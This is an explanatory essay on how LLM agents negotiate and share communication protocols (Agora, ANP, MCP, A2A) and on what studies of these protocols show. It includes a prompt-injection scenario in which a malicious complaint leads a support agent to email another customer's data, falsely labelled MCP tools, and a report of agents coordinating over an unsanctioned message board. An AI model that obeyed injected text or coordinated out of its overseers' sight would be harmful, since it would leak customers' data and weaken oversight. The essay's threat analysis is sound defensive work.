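In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) present Agora, a meta-protocol, or protocol for agreeing on other protocols. Co-author Michael Wooldridge had earlier tried to make agents' sincerity testable. Marro and colleagues argue that no single format is at once versatile, efficient and easy to implement. Ordinary language can express any request, but a language model has to process every message. Program code handles a fixed format efficiently, but somebody has to write it, and it covers only the cases its author anticipated.

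Agora therefore varies the method with how often the agents need it. For the refund, it would work like this:

1. The support agent sends its first requests in ordinary language, and the billing agent's model interprets each one.
2. When such requests become frequent, the two agents negotiate a format and write it into a protocol document, a plain-text description with everything another agent needs to follow the protocol.
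3. The agents refer to the document by its hash, a short string calculated from the text. No central body has to assign names.
4. Each agent's model can write a routine, a piece of ordinary code that handles messages in the agreed format. Later requests then need no language model.
5. If a routine fails or an unusual case comes up, the agents return to ordinary language.

The two sides need not change at the same time. A small shop with two refunds a month can let its model write each message, while the payment company uses a routine to handle thousands of refunds. For frequent exchanges that already have a human-written standard, agents should use that standard.

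A request under a negotiated refund protocol could look like this:

```json
{
  "protocolHash": "9c1e4b7a20d35f8861b0c2a94e7d13f5086ab2cd",
  "protocolSources": ["https://billing.example.com/protocols/refund.txt"],
  "body": "{\"payment_ref\": \"PAY-7713\", \"amount_cents\": 4000}"
}
```

If the billing agent does not have the document, it downloads a copy from the listed source and checks that the hash matches. If it can't use the protocol, it replies with the status "rejected". The hash is null for a message in ordinary language.

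The hash is meant to guarantee that both sides have the same text. However, Agora uses SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest company could prepare two versions of a refund protocol this way, so a real payment system would need a newer hash function.

### What the demonstrations cost

Marro and colleagues first tested Agora with two agents. One managed bookings for guided tours in London and ran on Llama 3 405B, and the other supplied weather forecasts and ran on GPT-4o. An exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average. Negotiating a protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043 in total, so the protocol paid for itself at the third use.

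In the larger demonstration, 85 assistant agents sent 1,000 requests to 15 server agents for services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. The requests cost $36.23 with ordinary language alone and $7.67 with Agora, a saving of 79%. The agents also called their models less often as the number of protocol documents grew.

Ordinary-language messages still accounted for 54% of Agora's cost. Checking whether an existing protocol was suitable took 22%, writing routines 17% and negotiation 6%. The agents spent more than three times as much looking for a usable convention as negotiating new ones. A well-known standard would avoid much of that search, because both sides would know where to look.

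The size of the saving depends on the set-up. The researchers gave a few assistants far more requests than the rest, which favours reuse. Every task took a single round of communication, and many of the tools were simplified imitations. The comparison measures cost but not accuracy, and its baseline is unstructured conversation. It therefore shows that fixed formats are cheaper than prose, which the designers of MCP would probably accept, but not that negotiated formats are better than published ones.

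The agents were also less independent than the phrase "without human intervention" suggests. The researchers chose how many exchanges had to take place before an agent sought a protocol. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three exchanges with a server on the same type of task, and started negotiating after five. A server requested a negotiation after ten ordinary-language exchanges with any assistants. In the example that Marro and colleagues call an emergent protocol, a restaurant's agent orders a driver from a delivery service, which checks the traffic with another agent. The researchers had connected these agents by hand, and the agents worked out how to talk over the connections.

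### What a negotiated protocol can settle

Two models agreed on the weather protocol without a committee. The booking agent proposed fields for the date, location, temperature, precipitation and weather condition. The weather agent added that temperatures would be in degrees Celsius, precipitation in millimetres, and dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD. Nobody had told the agents to discuss units, but they specified them and so avoided the ambiguity of a refund given as "40" with no unit.

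The agents also left gaps in the protocol. The weather condition must be "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy", so a response can't report fog. The location can be any string, and the protocol's example is "New York", without a state or country. A request for the weather in Springfield would comply with the protocol but still be ambiguous. Once routines have replaced the models, no model reads the request and could notice the ambiguity.

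Each protocol in the weather demonstration cost $0.043, so separate protocols for all 435 pairs among 30 agents would cost about $19. A refund protocol would cost more than a weather protocol, but machine-written connectors are probably cheap enough to weaken the original argument for a common standard. They would still require human attention, since somebody at each company may have to read what its agent agreed to.

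Somebody should read the protocols that agents negotiate, because the agents do not always have the same interests. In the demonstrations, both sides gained from a cheaper exchange. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, point out that Agora's design assumes a cooperative environment and defines no explicit threat model. A billing agent could propose a document in which "refunded" means that the payment company has queued the payment. The support agent's model might accept it, leaving the shop with a protocol that is clear but unfavorable. Lawyers can study a published standard before any agent relies on it, but not a protocol that two agents write during a customer's complaint.

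### The Agent Network Protocol

*Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar negotiation in the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), from an open-source community. The protocol has three layers. The lowest verifies identities and encrypts messages. It uses decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove who it is without a central registry. The middle layer is the meta-protocol layer. In the top layer, agents publish descriptions of themselves and find each other.

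An agent begins a negotiation by describing in ordinary language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back. It also suggests protocols. The other agent can accept one, refuse the request or make a counterproposal. Once they agree, each agent generates code for the protocol, and they test the code together on agreed data before using it. If their requirements change, they negotiate again.

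The joint test is useful for refunds. If the test data included a request for 40 euros and the expected result, the agents would discover that one routine pays 40 cents. But the test covers only the cases they think to include.

Chang and colleagues argue that protocols from human engineers are expensive, slow to change and hard to adapt to new situations, while conversation in ordinary language takes a lot of computation and is less accurate. They concede that negotiation between agents is slow too, and that repeating it for every exchange would use far too many resources. Agents could instead save their results and share them with others. Chang and colleagues don't settle how to reward agents for sharing, or how agents would choose one protocol from all those on offer, which is the matching game again.

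ANP has reached several standards forums without becoming a standard in any of them. W3C (2025), the web's main standards body, announced in May that one of its community groups had published the white paper as a first draft, which does not make it a W3C standard. *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) builds on ANP and is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the internet's standards process. Its co-authors work for China's three large telecoms operators and Huawei, among others. The October 2025 version was due to expire on 23 April 2026.

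*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) lists ANP as "Landing" and Agora as "Drafting". *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a paper on protocol risks in multi-agent systems, describes ANP's meta-protocol as optional. An agent can therefore use ANP to identify itself and call another agent's published interface without negotiating anything, which is close to what A2A already offers.

### Conventions that nobody plans

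The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied both designed and emergent conventions long before language models. Their 1995 paper, *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, concerns laws that a designer fixes before the agents start, such as traffic rules for mobile robots that must prevent collisions but still let every robot reach its destination. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that finding a suitable set of laws is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

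*On the Emergence of Social Conventions* (1997) studied how agents could reach a convention without a designer imposing it by law. Agents met at random and played coordination games, and each switched to another option if that option had earned more in total over the period the agent remembered. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that for a certain class of games this rule eventually leads every agent to a convention, and they used simulations to study how memory and the frequency of updates affect how quickly this happens. Somebody still had to give every agent the same learning rule.

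Language models have no such explicit rule. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether they reach conventions anyway. In the standard set-up, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained the results of its last five games but did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

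If the agents choose evenly among ten letters at first, a pair matches one time in ten, for an average result of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points each. But in groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every agent was using the same letter by population round 15. A population round is longer in larger groups. The older Llama 2 took more rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds, and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

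The agents reached a shared convention although nobody had told them to aim for one. But each agent's prompt stated the payoffs and listed the permitted letters, so the researchers had already defined what counted as a match. In the refund example, an agent also has to work out what the other side's words refer to.

### How a group acquires a bias

The ten letters were equally good, so each should have become the convention about equally often. But some won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A because each agent already preferred it. More surprisingly, groups favoured particular letters even when individual agents showed no preference.

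Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in a game with only two letters, Q and M. In its first game, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After a match, agents nearly always kept their letter, and after a miss they switched 97.3% of the time. The difference between the letters appeared after two misses, when an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time.

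By the third game, M's overall share had risen to 56.3%. Agents then met and matched on M more often, which reinforced its advantage. A developer who tested one agent with no history would have found nothing unusual. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test for bias in groups as well as in single agents, and the data support this.

A preference for the letter M is harmless, but a similar effect could matter in payments. If a group of billing agents drifted towards treating late refunds as normal, every agent might match its partners' expectations while customers waited. The experiment shows that successful coordination is no evidence that a group has chosen well, though it does not show that billing agents would behave this way, since the letters have no consequences outside the game.

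### How few agents can overturn a convention

Next, Ashery and colleagues started with groups that had already agreed on one of two letters. They added agents that always played the other letter and looked for the smallest number needed to convert everyone else. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

With language models, the threshold ranged from 2% for Llama 3, which was a single agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2, where the committed agents were a majority. Overturning a letter that groups seldom chose took fewer committed agents than overturning one they favoured. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

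The models can be compared only roughly, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five and the researchers measured their threshold somewhat differently. Still, the thresholds vary so widely that an operator could not safely apply the human figure of 25% to a group of agents. One faulty or malicious agent might be enough to change the convention in some groups, while in others a correction might fail even if half the agents supported it.

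Ashery and colleagues repeated the experiment with differently worded prompts and with random strings instead of letters, and biased agreement appeared each time. They acknowledge two other limits, that every group contained copies of one model and that pairs met at random. Companies' agents run on different models and deal mostly with regular partners, who could settle into separate local conventions. All four models also date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to current ones.

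### Comparing the ways to reach a convention

A negotiated protocol document resembles an emergent convention because the two agents that write it work out the rule themselves. It also resembles a published standard, because an agent that downloads it later has the written rule before its first exchange.

| | Published standard | Negotiated document | Emergent convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to write, but works at first contact | A few messages for each new need | Mismatches come before agreement |
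| Fit | Covers needs that many parties share | Covers the task at hand | Depends partly on the models' habits |
| Legibility to outsiders | Anyone can read it | Anyone with the document can read it | Outsiders must infer it from behaviour |
| Correction | A new version, which others must adopt | A new document with a new hash | Enough agents must persist with an alternative |
| Entry for newcomers | Implement the specification | Find the document and write a routine | Learn from failed exchanges |

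Whether a standard is faster than negotiation depends on whether we count the time spent developing it. Two agents can negotiate a format in minutes. A2A took eleven months to get from its announcement to version 1.0, but it is now ready for any new pair of agents. In the naming game, agents lose 50 points for each failure before they settle on a convention, but similar failures in a refund could leave a customer with the wrong amount.

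The clearest advantage of negotiation is that agents can fit a convention to their needs, especially in rare cases such as the rented jacket. An emergent convention might also fit well if agents keep the habits that work and drop the others. The naming game can't test this because no letter was better than another.

It matters more that outsiders can understand a convention when agents handle refunds than when they exchange weather forecasts. An auditor who asks why a billing agent paid a refund late can look up the rule in a standard, or in a protocol document if the company kept it. If the convention exists only in the agents' memories, the auditor can look for a pattern in past messages but can't tell whether an unusual payment broke the rule or followed an exception to it.

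Conventions are awkward to correct under MCP, under Agora, and when agents settle their own. MCP's incompatible versions show that publishing a better standard doesn't make everyone switch to it. Agora identifies each protocol document by its hash, so a company cannot quietly alter a document that others use, but the old text can also remain in use indefinitely. An emergent convention has no text to amend, and the naming game gives little guidance on how many agents must change before the rest follow.

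In the naming game, newcomers can learn a settled group's convention quickly. A Llama 3.1 agent that plays Q and fails to match its partner will almost certainly play M next, so it may need only one failure to join a group that uses M. Agents handling a refund have to agree on much more, including the currency, the deadline and the proof of damage. A newcomer might have to fail separately on each, and it would not know when it had learned them all.

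### The channel underneath

In each of these cases, designers fixed some conventions in advance. Agora prescribes HTTPS, JSON and three named fields before the agents exchange their first message. ANP fixes a path on a website, `/.well-known/agent-descriptions`, where other agents look for a list of agent descriptions. In the naming game, the researchers supplied the letters, the answer format and the program that compared the two choices. The third view therefore depends on some of what designers would fix under the first view, and the dispute is about how much more they should add.

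MCP and A2A could provide that base. An A2A extension could carry the hash of a negotiated document in a message's metadata. The two agents could then use A2A's task states and credentials while settling their own terms for rented jackets. If they failed to agree, they could still fall back on ordinary language.

Agents may also coordinate through channels that nobody provided for that purpose. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated over an unsanctioned message board. A company that logs only MCP and A2A traffic could miss a convention its agents formed elsewhere.

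## Whether a standard protocol makes agents coordinate better

A shared protocol could help agents connect, finish a joint task correctly, or finish it in less time and with fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Download totals and lists of supporters are relevant only to whether agents can connect. The support agent and the billing agent could connect and still refund the wrong amount, or take 40 messages to refund the right amount when four would have been enough.

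To measure the other two effects, researchers have to change only the protocol and keep the agents and the task the same, which few have tried.

### One workflow over MCP and A2A

Predoaia and colleagues ran the same fixed workflow over both protocols on 30 prompts, 20 of them complex. One agent drafts a formal model, two others check it, and a fourth coordinates the work and returns faulty drafts with feedback up to a set number of times. The language model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B drives two of the four agents, and the other two are ordinary programs.

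Both protocols connected the Java and Python parts of the system. They differed in how much work they gave the developers:

| Measure | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Coordination primitives used | 4 | 10 |
| Stages in one delegation | 2 | 6 |
| Requirements fully met, out of seven | 5 | 6 |

With MCP, an agent delegates by opening a connection and calling a tool. A2A adds stages such as discovering the agent, creating a task and tracking the task's state. The protocols differ on only one requirement, support for multi-turn conversations. Predoaia and colleagues judged this difference from the specifications because none of their agents asked for clarification.

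The study doesn't report how often either version produced a valid model, how long each took or how many tokens each used, so it can't show whether A2A's extra stages improved the result. The protocol also doesn't account for all of the extra code. A2A lets an agent answer with a plain message and no task, so a simpler A2A version was possible. The paper doesn't state the protocol versions, but one of MCP's two stages probably included the handshake that the July 2026 version dropped.

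### Four protocols on the same tasks

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared how well agents performed using A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), ANP and Agora. It excluded MCP because MCP is a standard for tools. In the main experiments, every agent ran on Qwen2.5-VL-72B with randomness turned off. The study used version 0.3.3 of the A2A developer kit, which predates A2A 1.0.

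Three of the scenarios concern coordination. In the first, teams of two to eight agents answer questions about documents, and a language model grades their work. In the second, a coordinator divides 1,000 questions among four workers. In the third, eight agents in a ring pass questions along while the researchers shut down three of them every two minutes.

| Result | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
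| Document tasks: average successes | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Document tasks: quality, from 1 to 5 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| Queue: mean seconds per answer | 9.70 | 9.66 | 11.36 | 13.14 |
| Shutdowns: answers found before | 14.74% | 14.76% | 14.88% | 14.91% |
| Shutdowns: answers found after | 14.57% | 13.64% | 12.94% | 12.12% |
| Shutdowns: seconds to recover | 8.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

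A2A's agents succeeded on 77% more document tasks than ACP's. Du and colleagues credit A2A's light messages and its agent cards, which suit a planner that assigns roles. But every protocol used the same model, prompts and workflow, so lighter messages could more easily explain faster answers than better ones. The results table also gives only averages for these tasks, without the number attempted or a margin of error.

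### Protocol or implementation

In the queue, Agora's agents took 3.47 seconds longer per answer than ACP's. With four workers, encoding and decoding a message took 4.00 milliseconds over Agora and 0.13 over ACP, a difference equal to about 0.1% of that gap. Du and colleagues plausibly attribute the delays to ANP's encrypted sessions and Agora's selection of routines, but they did not test either cause separately. The fastest answer took 0.24 seconds over ANP and 6.88 seconds over ACP. Since the same model was answering the same questions, something besides the message format probably differed.

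Du and colleagues built ProtocolRouter, a program that chooses a protocol for each part of a system. In the shutdown scenario it chose A2A, and the agents recovered in 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 seconds using A2A without the router. Recovery times for the four protocols by themselves differed by only 0.05 seconds, so here too the software around the protocol mattered far more than the choice of protocol.

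The account of the method is also inconsistent. According to the main text, each protocol kept its own way of retrying failed messages, but according to an appendix, the researchers turned those retries off and handled recovery in a common layer above the protocols. The discrepancy matters most for the shutdown scenario, where retries may determine whether a question is lost.

Du and colleagues report that the ranking of the protocols in the queue stayed the same with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the times they give for that check are between 0.1 and 4.1 milliseconds, far too short for a language model to answer a question. These times closely match the encoding times, so they can't show that the ranking for whole answers holds with other models. The researchers also planned to test a second implementation of each protocol, but report only that they expect the ranking to hold.

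ProtocolBench is good evidence that replacing one protocol's software with another's can change the results, but weak evidence that the written standards cause the change.

### Typed messages or free text

Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) varied the form of the messages in *CypherMAS* and kept the rest of the system fixed. Each of 25 agents has an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. Agents can write only to their neighbours, so a message may have to pass through many agents to reach the one with the right key, and the answer has to come back the same way. In one mode, agents choose among three message types with fixed fields (a request to decrypt, a response and a forwarded message), while in the other they write freely.

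The researchers tested eleven open-weight models on four network shapes. The table averages the success rates over the four shapes for some of the models:

| Model | Typed messages | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.5% | 97.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.0% | 99.0% |

Free text raised the average for most of the eleven models and lowered it for four. Each combination had only three runs, whose results often varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

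Agents using fixed fields still sent valid messages that nobody needed. GLM-5.2 agents arranged in a chain sent an average of 1,248 typed messages per run, of which 562 were duplicates. With free text, they needed only 573 model calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents showed the opposite pattern, making 581 calls with typed messages and 1,139 with free text.

By design, the task contains no ambiguous content, such as a refund of "40" with no currency. The experiment therefore tests whether types help agents route messages, but not whether shared definitions help them understand one another.

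*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) tested tool calls on 14 models and found that the effect of the format also depended on the model. GPT-5 did almost equally well with natural-language and structured calls, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 percentage points better with structured ones. Two models scored zero with structured calls, mostly because they failed to write valid JSON. The natural-language format used 25% fewer tokens in total.

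A shared message structure may still help developers improve a system later. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, found that automatically tuning agents' instructions had more potential when the agents' messages followed an explicit shared structure. This finding concerns the gain from tuning, and a system that gains a lot may have started from a low level.

### Failures between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined what goes wrong once agents can communicate. They collected traces (records of complete runs) from seven popular frameworks. Human experts studied 150 traces closely to identify 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the larger collection. Across 1,642 traces, 32.3% of the failures arose between agents, and the rest came from system design or poor checking of results.

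In these systems, agents failed to ask for clarification, withheld information, ignored what another agent had told them, or acted against their own reasoning. Incompatible message formats can explain few of the failures between agents, because each system ran inside a single framework and its agents already shared a format.

A richer format could prevent some omissions, such as a missing currency. A compulsory acknowledgement would reveal that a message had never arrived, but the billing agent's software could acknowledge a message that its model then ignored. No format can make an agent follow its own reasoning. Cemri and colleagues also consider standards such as MCP and A2A often insufficient to address these failures. A standard test of success, which A2A lacks, might do more to reduce failures of checking.

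The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the shares may have changed, but the same kinds of failure still occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. This could have happened even if every message was correctly formatted.

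### The cost of describing tools

MCP makes it easy to connect many tools, but the model needs each tool's definition in its input before it can choose one. The definition of `lookup_order` given earlier has 275 characters in compact form, or about 70 tokens at the usual rough rate of four characters to a token. Fifty such definitions take 50 × 70 = 3,500 tokens, and the host normally sends them again each time it calls the model. If the support agent calls its model eight times during one conversation, the definitions take up 8 × 3,500 = 28,000 input tokens, and the agent may use only one of the tools. This estimate assumes short definitions, and a tool with a dozen fields could need several times as many tokens.

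Hosts often remedy this by showing the model only the tools that suit the job. With five tools, the definitions in the same conversation take 8 × 5 × 70 = 2,800 tokens. The host can also start with one search tool and add other definitions when the model asks for them. If the model finds `lookup_order` on its first call, the definitions take 8 × 70 + 7 × 70 = 1,050 tokens, plus the text of the search itself. But a poor search may miss the right tool. Some model providers also charge less for text repeated across calls, which lowers the bill but doesn't reduce the amount of text the model has to process.

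None of these remedies requires a change to MCP, because the host already controls which tools it presents to the model. How serious the problem is therefore depends largely on the host's design.

### What the three views predict

A shared form for messages is not enough to make agents work reliably, since the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded happened among agents that could already exchange messages. CypherMAS gives some support to the view that capable agents do well once their messages arrive, even if a standard fixes only the form of exchanges. Several of the stronger models did as well or better when they wrote freely.

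People who want protocols to standardize meaning as well would expect fewer misunderstandings and wrong results. The failures between agents suggest a real problem, but none of these comparisons tests whether standardizing meaning would solve it. The typed messages in CypherMAS come closest, because "request" and "response" resemble FIPA's communicative acts, but they had no consistent advantage.

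On the third view, agents should get cheaper to run as they deal with each other repeatedly and settle their own conventions. Agora's developers reported large savings over plain conversation. In ProtocolBench, however, Agora was the slowest protocol on 1,000 similar requests, perhaps because the workers needed a language model for every answer anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) provides more direct evidence against this prediction from reference games, in which one player describes an object and the other has to pick it out. People who play together usually settle on short labels. Pairs of agents succeeded without forming such conventions and used about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people.

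### The missing experiment

A better test would have the same agents handle the same refunds under three arrangements. In the first, the support agent sends free text to a fixed address. In the second, it uses the core of A2A 1.0. The third adds an extension with compulsory fields for amount, currency, deadline and commitment to pay. The agents should receive the same definitions in all three, in prose if necessary. Otherwise they might do better in the third only because they had more information.

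The refunds should include ordinary cases, ambiguous ones such as "40" without a currency, and cases the extension's designers did not foresee, such as the rented jacket. The researchers should test several current models and pair some of them with a different model. Each arrangement needs two independent implementations with the same retry rules, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the standard from that of the software.

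Researchers comparing a standard protocol with free text on refund tasks should count wrong payments separately from refused or abandoned refunds, because a wrong payment is harder to undo. They should also record elapsed time and all tokens, including those for tool definitions and clarifying questions. A limit on message length would prevent free text from doing better only because its messages are longer. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) sets such limits at 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens.

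Three runs would be far too few. Suppose that agents handle 90% of refunds correctly with A2A's core and 95% with the extension. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 431

refunds in each condition. With three arrangements and two implementations of each, that makes 6 × 431 = 2,586 refunds per model.

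If the extension reduced wrong payments in the ambiguous cases under both implementations, that would be strong evidence for fixing meaning. The extra fields would be hard to justify if A2A's core did equally well. The rented jackets would show whether compulsory fields get in the way when a case does not fit them. The researchers could also test the third view by adding a fourth arrangement, in which agents negotiate a protocol and keep it for later refunds.

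## Whether tools and agents can be believed about themselves

Researchers who compare protocols usually build or choose the agents themselves, so nobody in the experiment gains by misdescribing one. A shop that connects to another company's software lacks that assurance, because it learns what a tool does from the tool's definition and what an agent does from its Agent Card, both written by the supplier.

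In the matching game, a company that departs from the shared format loses because its messages fail, but a developer who describes a tool falsely can gain. Suppose that clients run any tool marked as read-only without asking the user. A dishonest developer whose tool alters records gains 1 by marking it as read-only and 0 by labelling it truthfully, because the user, if asked, would refuse. Truthful labelling by everyone is therefore not an equilibrium. The dishonest developer still follows the format, and the false label works only because every client understands it in the same way.

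Many false descriptions are probably mistakes. A developer may change a tool and forget to update its description, or a payment company may overestimate what its billing agent can do.

### MCP's four behavioural hints

Since March 2025, an MCP server's developer has been able to attach four hints about behaviour to each tool:

| Annotation | What it indicates | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | `false` |
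| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | `true` |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | `false` |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or content | `true` |

The defaults describe the worst case, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that may delete things and reach external systems. The second and third hints matter only for tools that change something.

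The shop's developers can honestly annotate `lookup_order` like this:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

The shop runs this server itself, so its client can reasonably trust the hints and skip the confirmation. `openWorldHint` still needs care because, although the order database is a closed system, an order may contain a delivery note that a customer typed, and the model will read it.

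Suppose an outside company offers `check_address`, a tool described as checking the spelling of postal addresses. Its developer sets `readOnlyHint` to true, but the tool overwrites the address in the shop's customer records. The definition is valid, and MCP has no step that compares the hint with the code. A client that relies on the hint runs the tool without requiring approval. A stricter client requires an employee's approval, but the employee may give it after reading the same misleading description. A read-only database login would prevent the change however the tool is labeled.

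The cautious defaults protect against missing hints but not against false ones. A tool whose honest developer forgot the annotations therefore triggers more confirmation prompts than one whose dishonest developer filled them in falsely.

Whether to skip a confirmation prompt depends on how often the read-only label is wrong. If asking costs 5 cents of an employee's time and an unwanted change costs 50 euros, skipping the prompt saves money only if fewer than 0.05 / 50 = 1 in 1,000 calls to tools labeled read-only change a record. This assumes that the employee would catch every such call. The shop can estimate the error rate for its own server by testing it, but a stranger's annotations provide no evidence of how often they are wrong.

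### What a hint is worth without trust

MCP's designers saw this problem when they first discussed annotations, according to the Model Context Protocol project's March 2026 blog post on the subject. Co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

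They compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give a hint. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for MCP's Java developer kit, is closer to Hosmer's position. It warns clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

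The compromise does not specify how a client should recognise a trusted server. According to the March post, most clients trust any installed server. With such a client, the rule would not protect a shop that had installed the address checker. The post also reports that no MCP client lets users filter tools by annotation or shows the annotations in approval prompts. The closest feature in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users enable.

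The post also distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint informs a client's decision and should remain useful when some servers get it wrong. A proposed annotation that is valuable only when true needs to be a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. This is a sound rule, but `readOnlyHint` barely passes it. The post concedes that a client can't act on this hint from an untrusted server, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the client believes the hint. The annotation is useful mainly where trust already exists, as a convenient way for the shop's developers to inform the shop's own client.

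### What became of the proposals

The March post listed five proposals for new annotations or related features. Two were drafts, one on trust and sensitivity and one on a comprehensive set for governance and user interfaces. The other three, at an earlier stage, were `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

In May 2026, none of the five was among the 36 final or accepted proposals in Model Context Protocol's index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*. In mid-July, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed the first two as drafts, along with drafts on checks before a call and on model preferences. That list is not exhaustive, so the absence of the other three doesn't show that anyone rejected them. The charter belongs to an interest group that began in April and can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) still includes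 the rule on untrusted annotations in version 2026-07-28.

The group is considering whether a server should annotate each result as well as each tool. This would help with `lookup_order`, because one order may contain only a product and a price while another includes a customer's note, and a fixed label on the tool cannot distinguish them. But the server would write these annotations too, so the question of whether to trust it would remain.

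### Why safe tools can be dangerous together

A client that evaluates tools one at a time can misjudge the risk of using them together, even if their annotations are complete and accurate. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

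The shop's support agent could easily have all three, since it looks up customers' addresses, reads complaints from strangers and sends emails. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a message. A malicious complaint might therefore lead the agent to look up another customer's order and email the details to the attacker, even though each tool worked as described.

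Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer. The March post points out that an agent with unrestricted access to a code-running tool is at risk whether or not the tool was connected through MCP. But MCP makes it easy for users to combine tools from several servers whose developers know nothing of one another.

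The number of dangerous combinations grows quickly as tools are added. Suppose a session has four tools that read private data, three that bring in untrusted content and two that can send data out, with no tool in more than one group. Taking one tool from each group gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 dangerous combinations. Removing one sending tool leaves 12, and removing both leaves none.

The host is the natural place for a defence because it can see the whole session. It could mark the session as tainted once the agent reads untrusted content and from then on require approval before the agent sends anything. The existing hints give the host only part of the information it needs to do this. A tool that reads web pages and one that sends email may both be open-world, and none of the four hints identifies private data. A "read-only" tool can also leak data, since even a request for information contains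 whatever the model puts in it.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

A2A lets the payment company sign its Agent Card so that others can detect changes to it. The company removes the `signatures` field and any properties with default values from the card, then puts the remaining JSON into a canonical form with a fixed order and spacing. It adds a short header, such as:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
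  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "billing-key-1",
  "jku": "https://billing.example.com/jwks.json"
}
```

The header names the signing algorithm and the key, and may also give an address for the public key. The company uses its private key to sign the header and the card together. The shop's client prepares the card in the same way and checks the signature with the public key. If somebody has replaced the billing agent's address with their own, the check fails.

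The signer and the verifier must prepare the card in exactly the same way, but the A2A Protocol specification is not entirely clear about how. Its steps tell developers to remove properties with default values, yet its worked example keeps an optional field explicitly set to `false`. A developer who takes the steps literally could reject a genuine card.

Signatures are optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify them before trusting a card. In the agent framework AG2, signing and verification are separate settings that developers must turn on, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. The shop therefore gets no protection unless both companies act. An attacker who changes the address could also delete the signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards would not detect the change.

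A valid signature also proves little unless the shop knows whose key it is. An impostor can sign a false card with its own key and give the shop an address for the matching public key. The shop should compare the key with one it already trusts, or at least check that the address belongs to the payment company. Ghumare notes that after verifying the signature, a client must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

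If the key does belong to the payment company, the signature shows that the card came from the company and hasn't been altered since it was signed. It doesn't show that the billing agent can assess a torn jacket or that the company pays on time. The company can replace the agent's model without changing the card, and the old signature will remain valid. The company can also put manipulative instructions in a skill's description and sign them.

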